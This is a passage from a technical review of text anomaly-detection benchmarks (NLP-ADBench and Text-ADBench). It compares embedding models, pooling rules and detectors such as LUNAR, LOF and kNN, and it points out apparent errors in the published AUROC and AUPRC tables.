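| BBC News | Entertainment | 1,723 | 62 | 3.47% | 10.7% |
| N24News | Food | 57,994 | 1,828 | 3.06% | 9.5% |
| Email spam | Spam | 3,432 | 146 | 4.08% | 12.4% |
| SMS spam | Spam | 4,518 | 154 | 3.30% | 10.2% |
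| Emotion | Fear | 350,166 | 11,814 | 3.26% | 10.1% |
| Film reviews | Negative reviews | 24,882 | 1,487 | 5.64% | 16.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Negative reviews | 298,986 | 17,938 | 5.66% | 16.7% |

For each dataset, 70% of the normal texts form the reference set. The other 30% and all the anomalies form the test set. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the average. All three runs use the same anomalies, so averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few of them. With the 62 anomalies in BBC News, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. LUNAR's lead over LOF on that dataset, 0.973 to 0.956, could therefore be due to chance. On Yelp, which has nearly 18,000 anomalies, the standard error is only about 0.002.

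NLP-ADBench ran every method with the default settings from its original paper. This suits someone building a detector without labels, who couldn't tune the settings by AUROC. It may put some detectors at a disadvantage, though, because their inventors chose the defaults for tables with far fewer columns than an embedding has dimensions.

The benchmark compares 19 methods. Sixteen are pipelines that pair BERT or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with one of eight detectors: LOF, LUNAR, ECOD, the isolation forest, Deep SVDD, the autoencoder, the VAE and SO-GAAL. SO-GAAL trains one neural network to generate artificial outliers and another to tell them apart from the reference texts, then uses the second network to score new texts.

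The other three methods are end-to-end:

- CVDD starts from an older set of word vectors and learns several "context vectors" that represent normal text. It scores a text by its cosine distance from them.
- DATE trains a language model on normal text to recognise which words someone has replaced. A text in which the model does this badly gets a high score.
- FATE normally learns from a few labelled anomalies. Li and colleagues changed it to learn from normal text alone, so its results here say little about the original method.

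The list leaves out kNN and the one-class SVM, so it can't show whether LUNAR's trained network improves on the simple distance to the kth neighbour, probably the first comparison a builder would want. PyOD nevertheless cites the benchmark as the basis for three ready-made text pipelines. Its "fast" option pairs MiniLM with kNN, "balanced" pairs another small model, mpnet, with LUNAR, and "best", the only one Li and colleagues tested, pairs text-embedding-3-large with LUNAR.

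### Class labels as anomalies

Spam is the only anomaly class here that an operator would obviously want to catch. The others are ordinary texts. Li and colleagues chose these categories because they differ in meaning, arguing, for example, that entertainment stories differ significantly from stories about politics and business.

For the three news collections, this is a reasonable imitation of a new topic. The N24News reference set contains no food stories, just as the online shop's reference set contains no reports of fires, so a detector that flags the food stories can detect a missing subject. But food stories are normal in a newspaper, and a detector whose reference set covered the whole newspaper should accept them.

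Negative reviews are harder to justify as anomalies. They made up about half of both review collections before Li and colleagues cut them down, and they discuss the same films and restaurants as the positive reviews. The task is therefore to recognise sentiment after seeing only positive examples. Someone who wanted to find unhappy customers could instead sort by star rating or train a classifier on labelled reviews. The Emotion dataset similarly treats fearful messages as anomalies and messages expressing joy, love, anger, sadness or surprise as normal. A detector that responds only to subject and ignores tone would do badly on these three datasets, but it might still suit a shop that only needs to flag off-topic text.

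Category labels also limit even an ideal detector's score, because some texts in the anomalous category look just like normal ones. Li and colleagues give two examples of anomalies from AG News. One reports that US stocks should open slightly higher on a Tuesday, and the other that Indian shares are set for long-term gains. Both are labelled as world news but read like business news, a normal category in this dataset. Suppose a tenth of the world stories were indistinguishable from normal business stories. A detector that ranked all the other anomalies perfectly would rank those no better than chance, and its AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

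Li and colleagues present the two stories as subtle shifts in meaning that only a model that captures context well can detect. A problem with the labels or the choice of examples seems more likely. The original collection may have filed some business stories under world news, or a mix-up of category numbers may have made business the anomaly class. Each released text comes with its original category, so reading a few dozen anomalies would probably settle the question. A mix-up wouldn't invalidate the comparison between detectors, since they were all tested on the same texts, but it would mean they had detected business stories rather than world news.

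Each dataset also uses only one choice of anomaly class. AG News could supply four tasks, one for each category held out, and BBC News could supply five. A detector's average score across those tasks would describe it better than its score on one, especially since Xiao and Fan found that the choice of normal class noticeably changes the scores.

### Why the test set contains more anomalies

Holding out normal text for the reference set makes anomalies about three times as common in the test set as in the whole dataset. The test set contains all the anomalies but only 30% of the normal texts, so with n normal texts and a anomalies, the share of anomalies is a/(a + 0.3n). For AG News, this is 3,780/(3,780 + 28,328), or 11.8%, while the benchmark's table of datasets gives the share in the whole dataset, 3.85%.

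The higher figure is the right baseline for AUPRC because it is what guessing would score. Compared with 3.85%, an AUPRC of 0.15 on AG News would seem four times as good as guessing, but it is only about 1.3 times as good. LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings scored 0.692 in the main results, nearly six times the guessing level.

Even the 11.8% of anomalies in the AG News test set is probably far more than most inboxes contain. Suppose a detector catches half the anomalies and flags 2% of normal texts. On AG News, about 77% of its alarms would be correct. At the same rates, if only one message in a thousand were anomalous, about 2.4% of its alarms would be correct, and the shop's staff would read about 40 flagged messages for each real anomaly.

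### What the AUROC scores show

Replacing BERT embeddings with OpenAI's helps some detectors much more than others. The table gives each detector's AUROC on AG News and how many of the eight datasets it scored higher on with the OpenAI embeddings.

| Detector | BERT, AG News | OpenAI, AG News | Datasets where OpenAI scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 0.769 | 0.923 | 8 |
| LOF | 0.743 | 0.891 | 8 |
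| Autoencoder | 0.720 | 0.833 | 7 |
| VAE | 0.677 | 0.814 | 5 |
| ECOD | 0.632 | 0.764 | 6 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.449 | 0.595 | 5 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.667 | 0.468 | 3 |
| Isolation forest | 0.612 | 0.521 | 4 |

On AG News, BERT embeddings perform better than the OpenAI embeddings with an isolation forest but worse with LUNAR. The choice of detector also matters more with the OpenAI embeddings, where the best and worst detectors score 0.455 apart, compared with 0.321 for BERT.

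Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater number of coordinates, 3,072 instead of 768. Two embedding models aren't enough to show this, because OpenAI's model is also much newer and was trained differently. Li and colleagues' separate test, which shrinks the OpenAI embeddings to 768 coordinates, is better evidence on the effect of the number of coordinates. Cao and colleagues criticise the benchmark for covering so few embedding models.

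BERT is also at a disadvantage on long texts because it can process at most 512 tokens at a time. The average N24News article has 1,034, so unless Li and colleagues embedded the articles in pieces, BERT processed only about half of a typical one. This may explain some of LUNAR's improvement on that dataset from 0.628 to 0.832.

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings has the highest AUROC on five of the eight datasets: the three news collections, Emotion and Yelp. It scores below DATE on both spam collections, and on SMS spam its 0.719 is also below LOF's 0.786. On film reviews, ECOD scores highest with 0.737, followed by Deep SVDD with 0.656 and LUNAR with 0.647.

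The film review result is surprising, because Deep SVDD does poorly on most of the other datasets, and it may be wrong. Liu and colleagues ran LUNAR on the same reviews, with the same embedding model and type of split, and got 0.826, which is 0.18 higher than NLP-ADBench's score. With 1,487 anomalies, a difference that large can't be due to chance, so the two groups must have run the detector differently. If the higher score is right, LUNAR beats ECOD's 0.737 on film reviews too. The two groups' LUNAR scores are much closer on AG News, at 0.923 and 0.900, and almost the same on BBC News.

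Li and colleagues try to explain which method suits which dataset by measuring the average length of the texts, the variety of normal topics, and how heavily the anomalies rely on a few characteristic words. They suggest that short texts with characteristic words favour DATE, while longer texts on varied topics favour LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings. Their own figures fit this explanation badly. Emotion has the shortest texts and the heaviest use of characteristic words, but DATE scores only 0.629 there, against 0.933 for LUNAR. DATE wins on email spam, even though the emails average 238 tokens and rely less on characteristic words than most of the other datasets. LUNAR also wins on Yelp, which has no topic labels that would indicate variety. Eight datasets are also too few to establish such a rule.

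NLP-ADBench also reports differences in AUROC as relative percentages, which are hard to interpret. LUNAR's 0.923 on AG News is 52.6% higher than CVDD's 0.605, but the ratio means little because random guessing already scores 0.5. It is clearer to compare how often each method ranks a pair of one anomaly and one normal text in the wrong order. CVDD gets 39.5% of these pairs wrong and LUNAR gets 7.7% wrong.

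### An impossible pair of scores

AUROC and AUPRC are calculated from the same ranking, so the value of one limits the possible values of the other. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.598 and an AUPRC of 0.864 for ECOD with OpenAI embeddings on Yelp, but no single ranking of that test set can produce both.

To see why, suppose the AUROC is fixed at its unrounded value, 0.5984. The test set has five normal reviews for every anomaly. The ranking with the highest possible AUPRC puts 59.84% of the anomalies above every normal review and the remaining 40.16% below every normal review. AUROC is the share of anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly ranks higher, so this ranking gives the required 0.5984.

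Precision is then 1 until recall reaches 0.5984. Beyond that point, every normal review is also above the threshold. The test set has five normal reviews per anomaly, so precision at recall r falls to r/(r + 5), the lowest possible at that recall. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) gives the general formula as πr/(1 − π + πr), where π is the share of anomalies, here 1/6.

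The highest possible AUPRC is the area under this curve:

0.5984 + ∫ r/(r + 5) dr, from r = 0.5984 to r = 1

This equals 1 − 5 ln(6/5.5984), or 0.654. The anomalies at the bottom contribute only 0.055, because precision there never exceeds 1/6.

No other arrangement can do better. Let x be the share of normal reviews that rank above the threshold at recall r, so that precision is r/(r + 5x). The average of x over all recall levels must equal 1 minus the AUROC, or 0.4016. Precision falls steeply as x rises from 0, then more slowly. Having a few normal reviews above the threshold at every recall level therefore lowers average precision more than having all of them above it at some levels and none at the others. Average precision falls least when the levels with all of them are the highest recall levels, where r/(r + 5) is largest, as in the arrangement above.

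The reported 0.864 is 0.21 above this ceiling. Working backwards, an AUPRC of 0.864 would require an AUROC of at least 0.839.

Tied scores can inflate AUPRC. When a detector gives many texts the same score, some programs draw the curve across the tie as a straight line. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten tools and found that this method can overestimate AUPRC. Because the tools connected the points on the curve differently, they could give different AUPRC values, although most computed identical AUROC values.

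In the extreme case where a detector gives every Yelp review the same score, it is no better than guessing, and its AUPRC should be 0.167. But a program that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line to the end would report 0.58, the average of 1 and 0.167.

But ties can't explain the figure for ECOD. Even with straight-line interpolation, the AUPRC can't exceed A + π(1 − A), where A is the AUROC. For ECOD on Yelp, this limit is 0.665.

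A better explanation may be that someone computed this AUPRC with normal reviews as the positive class. Guessing would then score 5/6, or 0.833, so 0.864 would be unremarkable for a weak detector. The mistake can't have affected every row, because the autoencoder's scores for Yelp are consistent with each other.

In other rows for OpenAI embeddings, the AUPRC is also too high for the AUROC. This affects the VAE on Yelp, and ECOD, the autoencoder and the VAE on Emotion. *Beyond Fluent Responses* chose its detectors partly by their AUPRC on Emotion, so it may have selected its autoencoders because of a faulty figure.

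LUNAR has the opposite problem on the same two datasets, where its reported AUPRC is too low for its AUROC. On Yelp, its AUROC of 0.945 means that 5.5% of the normal reviews, or about 4,900, rank above an average anomaly. About 9,000 anomalies also rank above a typical anomaly, so precision at that point should be around 0.65. Even if the normal reviews were ranked in the way that lowers AUPRC the most, it would be at least 0.57, but NLP-ADBench reports 0.452. On Emotion, the AUROC of 0.933 requires an AUPRC of at least 0.40, but the reported value is 0.311.

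In these cases the AUROC could be the wrong number. LUNAR's AUPRC of 0.452 on Yelp allows an AUROC of at most about 0.90. The true value could be well below that, in which case LUNAR might have lost to LOF, which scored 0.873. Two of LUNAR's five wins are on Emotion and Yelp, and Liu and colleagues didn't test on either dataset.

### Repeated scores

The AUROC table has a different problem, because several pipelines have exactly the same score to four decimal places on the same dataset.

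| Dataset | AUROC | Pipelines with this score |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.9263 | OpenAI with LOF; OpenAI with ECOD |
| Email spam | 0.6937 | BERT with Deep SVDD; OpenAI with isolation forest |
| Email spam | 0.4440 | BERT with SO-GAAL; OpenAI with SO-GAAL |
| Emotion | 0.7067 | OpenAI with autoencoder; OpenAI with VAE |
| Emotion | 0.5889 | BERT with ECOD; OpenAI with isolation forest |
| Emotion | 0.5594 | BERT with autoencoder; BERT with VAE |
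| Emotion | 0.5031 | BERT with SO-GAAL; OpenAI with SO-GAAL |
| Yelp | 0.6441 | BERT with autoencoder; BERT with VAE |
| Yelp | 0.5871 | BERT with Deep SVDD; OpenAI with isolation forest |

The table of 152 scores contains nine such matches, all on the same three datasets. We would expect fewer than one in the table by chance.

Some of the matches could be genuine. If an autoencoder and a VAE both failed to learn anything and returned roughly the average embedding for every text, they would rank the texts in almost the same order. But that can't explain why Deep SVDD on BERT embeddings matches an isolation forest on OpenAI embeddings on both email spam and Yelp, so someone may have copied results into the wrong row.

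This affects the isolation forest most, because three of its eight scores with OpenAI embeddings match those of a different detector with BERT. One of them is the 0.694 on email spam, which differs sharply from the isolation forest's results in other studies. A copying error would explain that gap just as well as different settings, which had seemed the likely reason.

Li and colleagues ran LUNAR on AG News with the full OpenAI embeddings twice, once for the main table and once when they tested shorter embeddings. The two AUROCs differ by about 0.02. The AUPRCs differ much more, at 0.692 in the main table and 0.562 in the other. With 3,780 anomalies, the error from the choice of test texts is only about 0.003 in AUROC. Randomness in LUNAR's training may account for the rest, or a setting may have changed between runs. Either way, an AUROC lead of 0.02 in this benchmark isn't good evidence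 that one detector is better than another.

### Results without the doubtful datasets

Leaving out email spam, Emotion and Yelp shows how much the conclusions depend on those three datasets. The other five have no repeated scores, and their AUROC and AUPRC values for OpenAI embeddings are compatible.

| Method | Average AUROC, all eight datasets | Average AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with LUNAR | 0.863 | 0.819 |
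| OpenAI with LOF | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| DATE | 0.766 | 0.785 |
| OpenAI with autoencoder | 0.748 | 0.732 |
| FATE, adapted | 0.709 | 0.734 |
| OpenAI with ECOD | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| BERT with LOF | 0.689 | 0.712 |
| BERT with LUNAR | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| OpenAI with isolation forest | 0.547 | 0.501 |

LUNAR's lead over LOF shrinks from 0.043 to 0.013, which is too small to show which is better. The smaller lead also depends heavily on the disputed film review score. With Liu and colleagues' figure for LUNAR on that dataset, LUNAR's average over the five datasets would be 0.855, though LOF's score might also change if someone retested it the same way.

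The benefit of the OpenAI embeddings for LOF and LUNAR is more robust, since both detectors improve on all five remaining datasets. The isolation forest still does poorly with these embeddings, and its average over the five datasets is no better than guessing.

The good results on tone, by contrast, are mostly doubtful. LUNAR scores 0.933 on Emotion and 0.945 on Yelp, which suggests that embeddings can reveal a change of tone as well as a change of topic. Without those two datasets, the benchmark's only evidence of this is the film reviews, where the best pipeline reaches 0.737.

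The averages also weaken one of the benchmark paper's main claims. Li and colleagues state in the abstract of the November 2025 conference version that two-step methods "consistently outperform" end-to-end ones. But DATE has a higher average than all but two of the sixteen pipelines, including all those that use BERT, whichever set of datasets one uses. The claim holds only for the best detectors with the OpenAI embeddings, and even those lose to DATE on spam.

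The doubtful scores should be fairly easy to check, because Li and colleagues have released embeddings for all eight datasets. ECOD on Yelp would be the best place to start. ECOD has no settings to choose and no randomness of its own, so a new run should differ from the published one only because of the split between reference and test texts. Judging by ECOD's published running times, the run would take around ten minutes on a laptop with enough memory.

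Anyone repeating the test should try it both with and without standardising the embeddings. PyOD's documentation describes standardising as part of the benchmark's procedure, but Li and colleagues don't mention it in their paper. It doesn't affect ECOD, but it could greatly affect LOF and the autoencoder, whose scores depend on the scale of the embedding values.

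## Comparing embedding models and pooling rules

Li and colleagues tested only two embedding models in NLP-ADBench, too few to show what makes one better than another. Xiao and Fan compared 14 in Text-ADBench (revised August 2026). Nine of the 14 are versions of three language models, each trained in three ways, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of training.

Earlier comparisons suggested that an embedding model's training matters. In *BED*, Owen, Ahmed and Kumar (2023) ran LOF on embeddings from three models and got an AUROC of 0.884 with BERT, 0.937 with MPNet and 0.941 with Universal Sentence Encoder. The last two models were trained to represent whole sentences, which was not an aim of BERT's original training. Xu, Gábor and colleagues (2023) tested 22 algorithms on 17 text collections, using single-language and multilingual versions of Sentence-BERT, a form of BERT trained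 to compare sentences.

### Four kinds of embedding model

GloVe, from 2014, gives each word one static vector of 300 numbers, and a text's embedding is the average of its words' vectors. The word "charge" therefore has the same vector in "my phone won't charge" and "a charge on my card". Averaging also discards word order, so "the parcel never arrived but the refund did" and "the refund never arrived but the parcel did" get identical embeddings.

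BERT computes a new vector for each token from the whole text, so "charge" gets a different vector in each of those sentences. It learned to do this by predicting hidden words, a task that doesn't directly reward giving similar texts similar vectors. Xiao and Fan use the large version, which has 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and produces 1,024 numbers per token.

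The third kind starts from a language model that generates text. Xiao and Fan use LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters and produce 4,096 numbers per token. A text generator normally computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, because it learned to predict what comes next. LLM2Vec, a method for turning such models into embedding models, removes this restriction and trains them further. Three versions of each model are available:

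- The first has only learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides.
- The second has also had contrastive training without labels, in which each matching pair comes from processing the same text twice.
- The third has had contrastive training with labels instead, using pairs of texts known to be related, such as a question and its answer.

The labels in the third version mark related texts, not anomalies, so a detector built on it still needs no anomaly labels.

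Commercial services are the fourth kind. The shop sends a message to a provider such as OpenAI and receives one finished vector. It doesn't have to run a large model itself, but it can't choose the pooling rule, and its customers' messages leave the company. If the provider withdraws the model, the shop must re-embed its whole reference set with another, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

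Running one of the open 7-billion-parameter models takes about 20 times as much computation per token as running BERT's large version.

### Pooling and long texts

Suppose a message consists of the three tokens "charger", "caught" and "fire", and a model gives them the vectors (0.9, 0), (0.3, 0.6) and (0, 1.2). Mean pooling averages the three vectors. Weighted-mean pooling gives later tokens more weight; here the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, which in practice usually belongs to a marker for the end of the text.

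| Pooling rule | Embedding | Cosine distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.45 |
| Weighted mean | (0.25, 0.8) | 0.70 |
| Last token | (0, 1.2) | 1.00 |

If the nearest reference text is an ordinary question about a charger, embedded at (1, 0), the choice of pooling rule more than doubles the anomaly score. In a language model, the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, so using it alone need not waste the information in the other tokens. BERT has a similar option in the marker that it adds before the first word.

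Embedding models also limit how long a text can be. Xiao and Fan list limits of 512 tokens for GloVe and BERT and at least 8,191 for the others. Software commonly truncates longer texts, dropping everything after the limit. If a customer writes 600 tokens about a late delivery and mentions a fire only in the last paragraph, a BERT embedding contains nothing about the fire. Truncation also changes last-token pooling, because the final token then falls at an arbitrary cutoff rather than at the end of the text.

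The shop could split long messages into pieces and embed each one. Averaging the pieces would dilute a short anomalous passage, much as mean pooling dilutes 50 unusual tokens in a 1,000-token text. Scoring the message by its highest-scoring piece avoids this but causes more false alarms on long messages. If each normal piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a message of ten pieces would have a 9.6% chance.

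### The design of Text-ADBench

The benchmark has 12 tasks built from eight collections. In every task the detectors learn from normal texts only.

| Task | Normal texts | Anomalies | Reference texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 19 discussion groups | For-sale posts | 10,419 | 7,876 |
| Reuters | News on earnings and acquisitions | Other news | 4,435 | 4,723 |
| IMDB | Positive film reviews | Negative reviews | 10,000 | 40,000 |
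| SST2 | Positive sentences from film reviews | Negative sentences | 10,000 | 58,078 |
| SMS spam | Genuine messages | Spam | 3,000 | 2,534 |
| Enron | Email from the two busiest accounts | Email from accounts with one message | 10,000 | 21,924 |
| Web of Science | Psychology abstracts, as described | Abstracts from six other fields | 28,918 | 18,065 |
| DBpedia (five tasks) | One class of encyclopedia entries | Four other classes | 20,000 each | About 45,000 each |

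The description of the Web of Science task doesn't match its size. With 31% anomalies in the test set, about 41,000 of the collection's 46,985 abstracts must be normal, which is far too many for one field out of seven. Probably one field is the anomaly and the other six are normal. This wouldn't affect the comparison between models, but it would make the task more like 20 Newsgroups, where one subject is missing from a varied reference set.

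Of the 33 embeddings, one comes from GloVe, two from BERT, three from OpenAI and 27 from nine versions of the language models, each used with three pooling rules. Xiao and Fan tested all 33 with ten detectors and averaged the results over five runs. The detectors are kNN, LOF, the one-class SVM, kernel density estimation, PCA, the isolation forest, ECOD, the autoencoder, Deep SVDD and DPAD. DPAD trains a neural network to map normal texts to short vectors that lie close to their neighbours, then applies kNN to those vectors.

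Xiao and Fan mostly compare embeddings by their average AUROC over the ten detectors. This reduces the influence of any one detector, but it includes weak detectors that a builder would avoid. By this measure, the choice of embedding matters about as much as the choice of detector. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the embeddings range from 0.607 to 0.808 and the detectors from 0.631 to 0.789.

### What contrastive training changes

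The following scores are averages over the ten detectors, with last-token pooling.

| Model and training | Reuters | First DBpedia task | SMS spam | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, hidden tokens only | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive with labels | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.575 |
| LLaMA-3, hidden tokens only | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.909 | 0.626 |
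| LLaMA-3, contrastive without labels | 0.780 | 0.635 | 0.900 | 0.544 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive with labels | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.622 |
| Mistral, hidden tokens only | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.878 | 0.720 |
| Mistral, contrastive without labels | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.849 | 0.569 |
| Mistral, contrastive with labels | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.531 |

On Reuters, contrastive training without labels raises LLaMA-2's AUROC from 0.648 to 0.925. The model stays the same size and its embeddings still have 4,096 dimensions, so neither factor can explain the gain.

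A larger model doesn't necessarily beat much simpler ones. GloVe outscores the first version of LLaMA-2 on eight of the 12 tasks, whichever pooling rule LLaMA-2 uses. The four exceptions are the two film-review tasks, SMS spam and Web of Science. Averaged over all 12 tasks, GloVe scores 0.661, BERT with mean pooling scores 0.677, and this version of LLaMA-2 scores at most 0.627.

The same training harms LLaMA-3. On the first DBpedia task, contrastive training without labels lowers its AUROC from 0.769 to 0.635, while training with labels raises it to 0.880. Training without labels mostly damages the last token's vector. With mean pooling, LLaMA-3's average over the 12 tasks barely changes, from 0.711 to 0.713. Contrastive training shapes the vector produced by the pooling rule used during training, so the model may give poor vectors under a different rule. Text-ADBench did not test this explanation.

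Training with labels is the safer choice because, with last-token pooling, it gives all three models their highest average over the 12 tasks, between 0.792 and 0.808. But it lowers Mistral's score on 20 Newsgroups from 0.720, the best average of any embedding on that task, to 0.531, possibly because the for-sale posts advertise things that the normal groups discuss, such as computer parts and cars. A model that has learned to group texts by subject may put an advert for a hard disk among technical questions about hard disks. A shop trying to detect adverts in its support inbox could have the same problem.

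All eight collections are public and older than these language models, so the models' pretraining data may include some of the test texts. That could raise their scores on the benchmark above what they would be on private messages, but it can't easily explain why versions of the same model differ so much.

### Which pooling rule works best

The following table gives the average over all ten detectors and 12 tasks, calculated from the published scores.

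| Model and training | Mean | Weighted mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, hidden tokens only | 0.627 | 0.621 | 0.607 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | 0.739 | 0.738 | 0.798 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive with labels | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| LLaMA-3, hidden tokens only | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.756 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive without labels | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive with labels | 0.808 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
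| Mistral, hidden tokens only | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Mistral, contrastive without labels | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.763 |
| Mistral, contrastive with labels | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.793 |

Last-token pooling beats mean pooling for six of the nine versions, and Xiao and Fan conclude that it has a significant advantage in most cases. The two kinds of mean pooling perform almost equally well on average.

Much of the advantage comes from particular tasks. On SMS spam, last-token pooling beats mean pooling with all nine versions, and the weighted mean beats the plain mean with eight of the nine. The end of a text message may therefore be especially informative, since spam often closes with a phone number or terms and conditions. For LLaMA-2 with labelled training, SMS spam and Web of Science account for nearly all of the difference. Over the other ten tasks, last-token pooling averages 0.811 and mean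 pooling 0.808.

The advantage also depends on the detector. With kNN and the three models that had labelled training, mean pooling is at least as good:

| Model, contrastive with labels | kNN, mean | kNN, last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.880 | 0.830 |
| Mistral | 0.828 | 0.827 |

Text-ADBench therefore gives no reason to prefer the last token when these models are used with kNN. BERT also does better with mean pooling than with its opening [CLS] token, averaging 0.677 compared with 0.635. The difference is largest on Reuters, where mean pooling scores 0.803 and the [CLS] token scores 0.601.

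The Enron results for LLaMA-3 with labelled training can't be used to compare pooling rules, because seven of the ten detectors each have exactly the same score under all three rules. Xiao and Fan may have loaded the same embeddings three times by mistake.

### Comparing OpenAI's models with the open ones

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large averages 0.777 over the 12 tasks, below the best versions of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 at 0.808. But DPAD lowers its average. With all three OpenAI models, DPAD gets close to 0.5 on almost every task, usually exactly 0.5000, as if it gave every text the same score. Its network may have mapped all the texts to the same point, a failure similar to one that can affect Deep SVDD.

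Without DPAD, the leading models are nearly equal. The older text-embedding-ada-002 averages 0.810, text-embedding-3-large 0.807, LLaMA-2 with labelled training and last-token pooling 0.805, and LLaMA-3 with labelled training and mean pooling 0.804.

The ranking of these models also depends on the mix of tasks. Five of the 12 tasks come from DBpedia, where text-embedding-3-large does especially well. If those five counted as one task, text-embedding-3-large would average 0.729 and LLaMA-2 0.748. If SMS spam were left out instead, text-embedding-3-large would lead LLaMA-2, 0.819 to 0.795.

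The gap between embedding models is widest on SMS spam. Averaged across detectors, including DPAD, text-embedding-3-large scores 0.654 and LLaMA-2 with labelled training and last-token pooling scores 0.914. Most of the gap comes from a few detectors. With ECOD, text-embedding-3-large scores 0.269 and LLaMA-2 scores 0.900, but with LOF, text-embedding-3-large scores higher, at 0.863 to 0.793. This could happen if text-embedding-3-large places spam unusually close to the centre of the data, since ECOD flags extreme values and LOF compares local densities.

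The DPAD failure raises, rather than lowers, some of the AUPRC figures from which Xiao and Fan conclude that OpenAI's models perform much better than the others. On SST2, DPAD has an AUPRC of 0.7595 with all three OpenAI models, despite an AUROC of 0.5. This matches the inflated value that straight-line interpolation gives for tied scores, which is the average of 1 and the share of anomalies (here about 0.52). With text-embedding-ada-002, DPAD's meaningless 0.760 is almost as high as kNN's 0.763.

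Leaving the DPAD detector out of the average can change which embedding ranks first. On Web of Science, text-embedding-3-large has the highest average AUPRC, at 0.458. Without DPAD, its average drops to 0.444, below the 0.451 of LLaMA-2 with labelled training and last-token pooling. On tasks where the other detectors do very well, such as Reuters, including DPAD lowers OpenAI's average AUPRC.

The same formula shows another error on Reuters, where DPAD's AUPRC of 0.8116 implies that 62% of the test texts are anomalies, but Xiao and Fan list 45%. So the AUPRC baseline there is probably much higher than the published 45%.

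Newer commercial models aren't always better either. In TAD-Bench, where Cao and colleagues included anomalies in the reference set, text-embedding-ada-002 had a higher average AUROC than text-embedding-3-large with each of the eight detectors at default settings, though the difference with LOF was only 0.001. Liu and colleagues reviewed the TAD-Bench scores and found that no embedding model was consistently best, even when each was paired with its best detector. They concluded that testing every combination of model and detector to find the right one may be impractical.

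### Whether deep detectors add anything

Xiao and Fan argue that detectors based on neural networks have no advantage over simpler ones when the embeddings come from large language models. They compare the best score each detector gets on each task with any of the 33 embeddings. The table gives the average of these best scores, the average over all embeddings, and the averages with two fixed embeddings.

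| Detector | Best embedding for each task | All 33 embeddings | text-embedding-3-large | LLaMA-3, labelled training, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.907 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| One-class SVM | 0.897 | 0.747 | 0.822 | 0.805 |
| Autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.845 | 0.880 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.893 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| LOF | 0.882 | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.840 |
| DPAD | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.505 | 0.845 |
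| PCA | 0.859 | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.850 | 0.701 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| ECOD | 0.809 | 0.631 | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Isolation forest | 0.805 | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.745 |

With the best embedding for each task, kNN leads the autoencoder by 0.907 to 0.895. But picking the best of 33 embeddings requires test labels, which the shop doesn't have. It also favours detectors whose scores vary widely between embeddings. The one-class SVM, for example, ranks second by this measure but fifth when scores are averaged over all embeddings.

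Averaged over all 33 embeddings, the autoencoder scores 0.789 and kNN scores 0.777, which contradicts the claim that deep detectors add nothing. But this average gives poor embeddings as much weight as good ones, and someone building a detector would not choose an embedding at random.

Most of the autoencoder's lead comes from one task, Enron, where it averages 0.875 and kNN averages 0.789. kNN's lead comes almost entirely from another, IMDB. The published "best" figures omit a few higher scores that appear in the detailed tables. With those scores included, kNN leads by 0.908 to 0.898, but without IMDB the two are nearly equal, at 0.924 and 0.922.

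Fixing the embedding in advance is closer to what someone building a detector can do. kNN then beats the autoencoder by 0.033 with text-embedding-3-large and ties with it at 0.880 with LLaMA-3. The 0.880 is a more useful estimate of what kNN can achieve on these tasks than the 0.907 obtained by choosing the embedding with hindsight, but it is still somewhat optimistic because the same tasks helped identify these two embeddings as good ones.

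The evidence suggests that kNN is a strong default that needs no training, though an autoencoder may do better with some embeddings. Deep SVDD and DPAD score below kNN in every column. However, Deep SVDD does much better here with text-embedding-3-large than it did in NLP-ADBench, where it was worse than guessing on half of the datasets. The settings probably differ, so neither benchmark gives a definitive ranking of trainable detectors.

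Text-ADBench also includes two end-to-end methods, CVDD and DATE. CVDD averages 0.711 with GloVe vectors and 0.519 with BERT's. LOF averages more with the same vectors, at 0.741 and 0.763, although Xiao and Fan report that CVDD has a slight advantage over the two-step pipelines that use them. DATE averages 0.694 on the 11 tasks with reported scores. On SMS spam it scores 0.729, while Liu and colleagues obtained 0.967 with it on a different split of the same kind of data.

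### Newer and multilingual models

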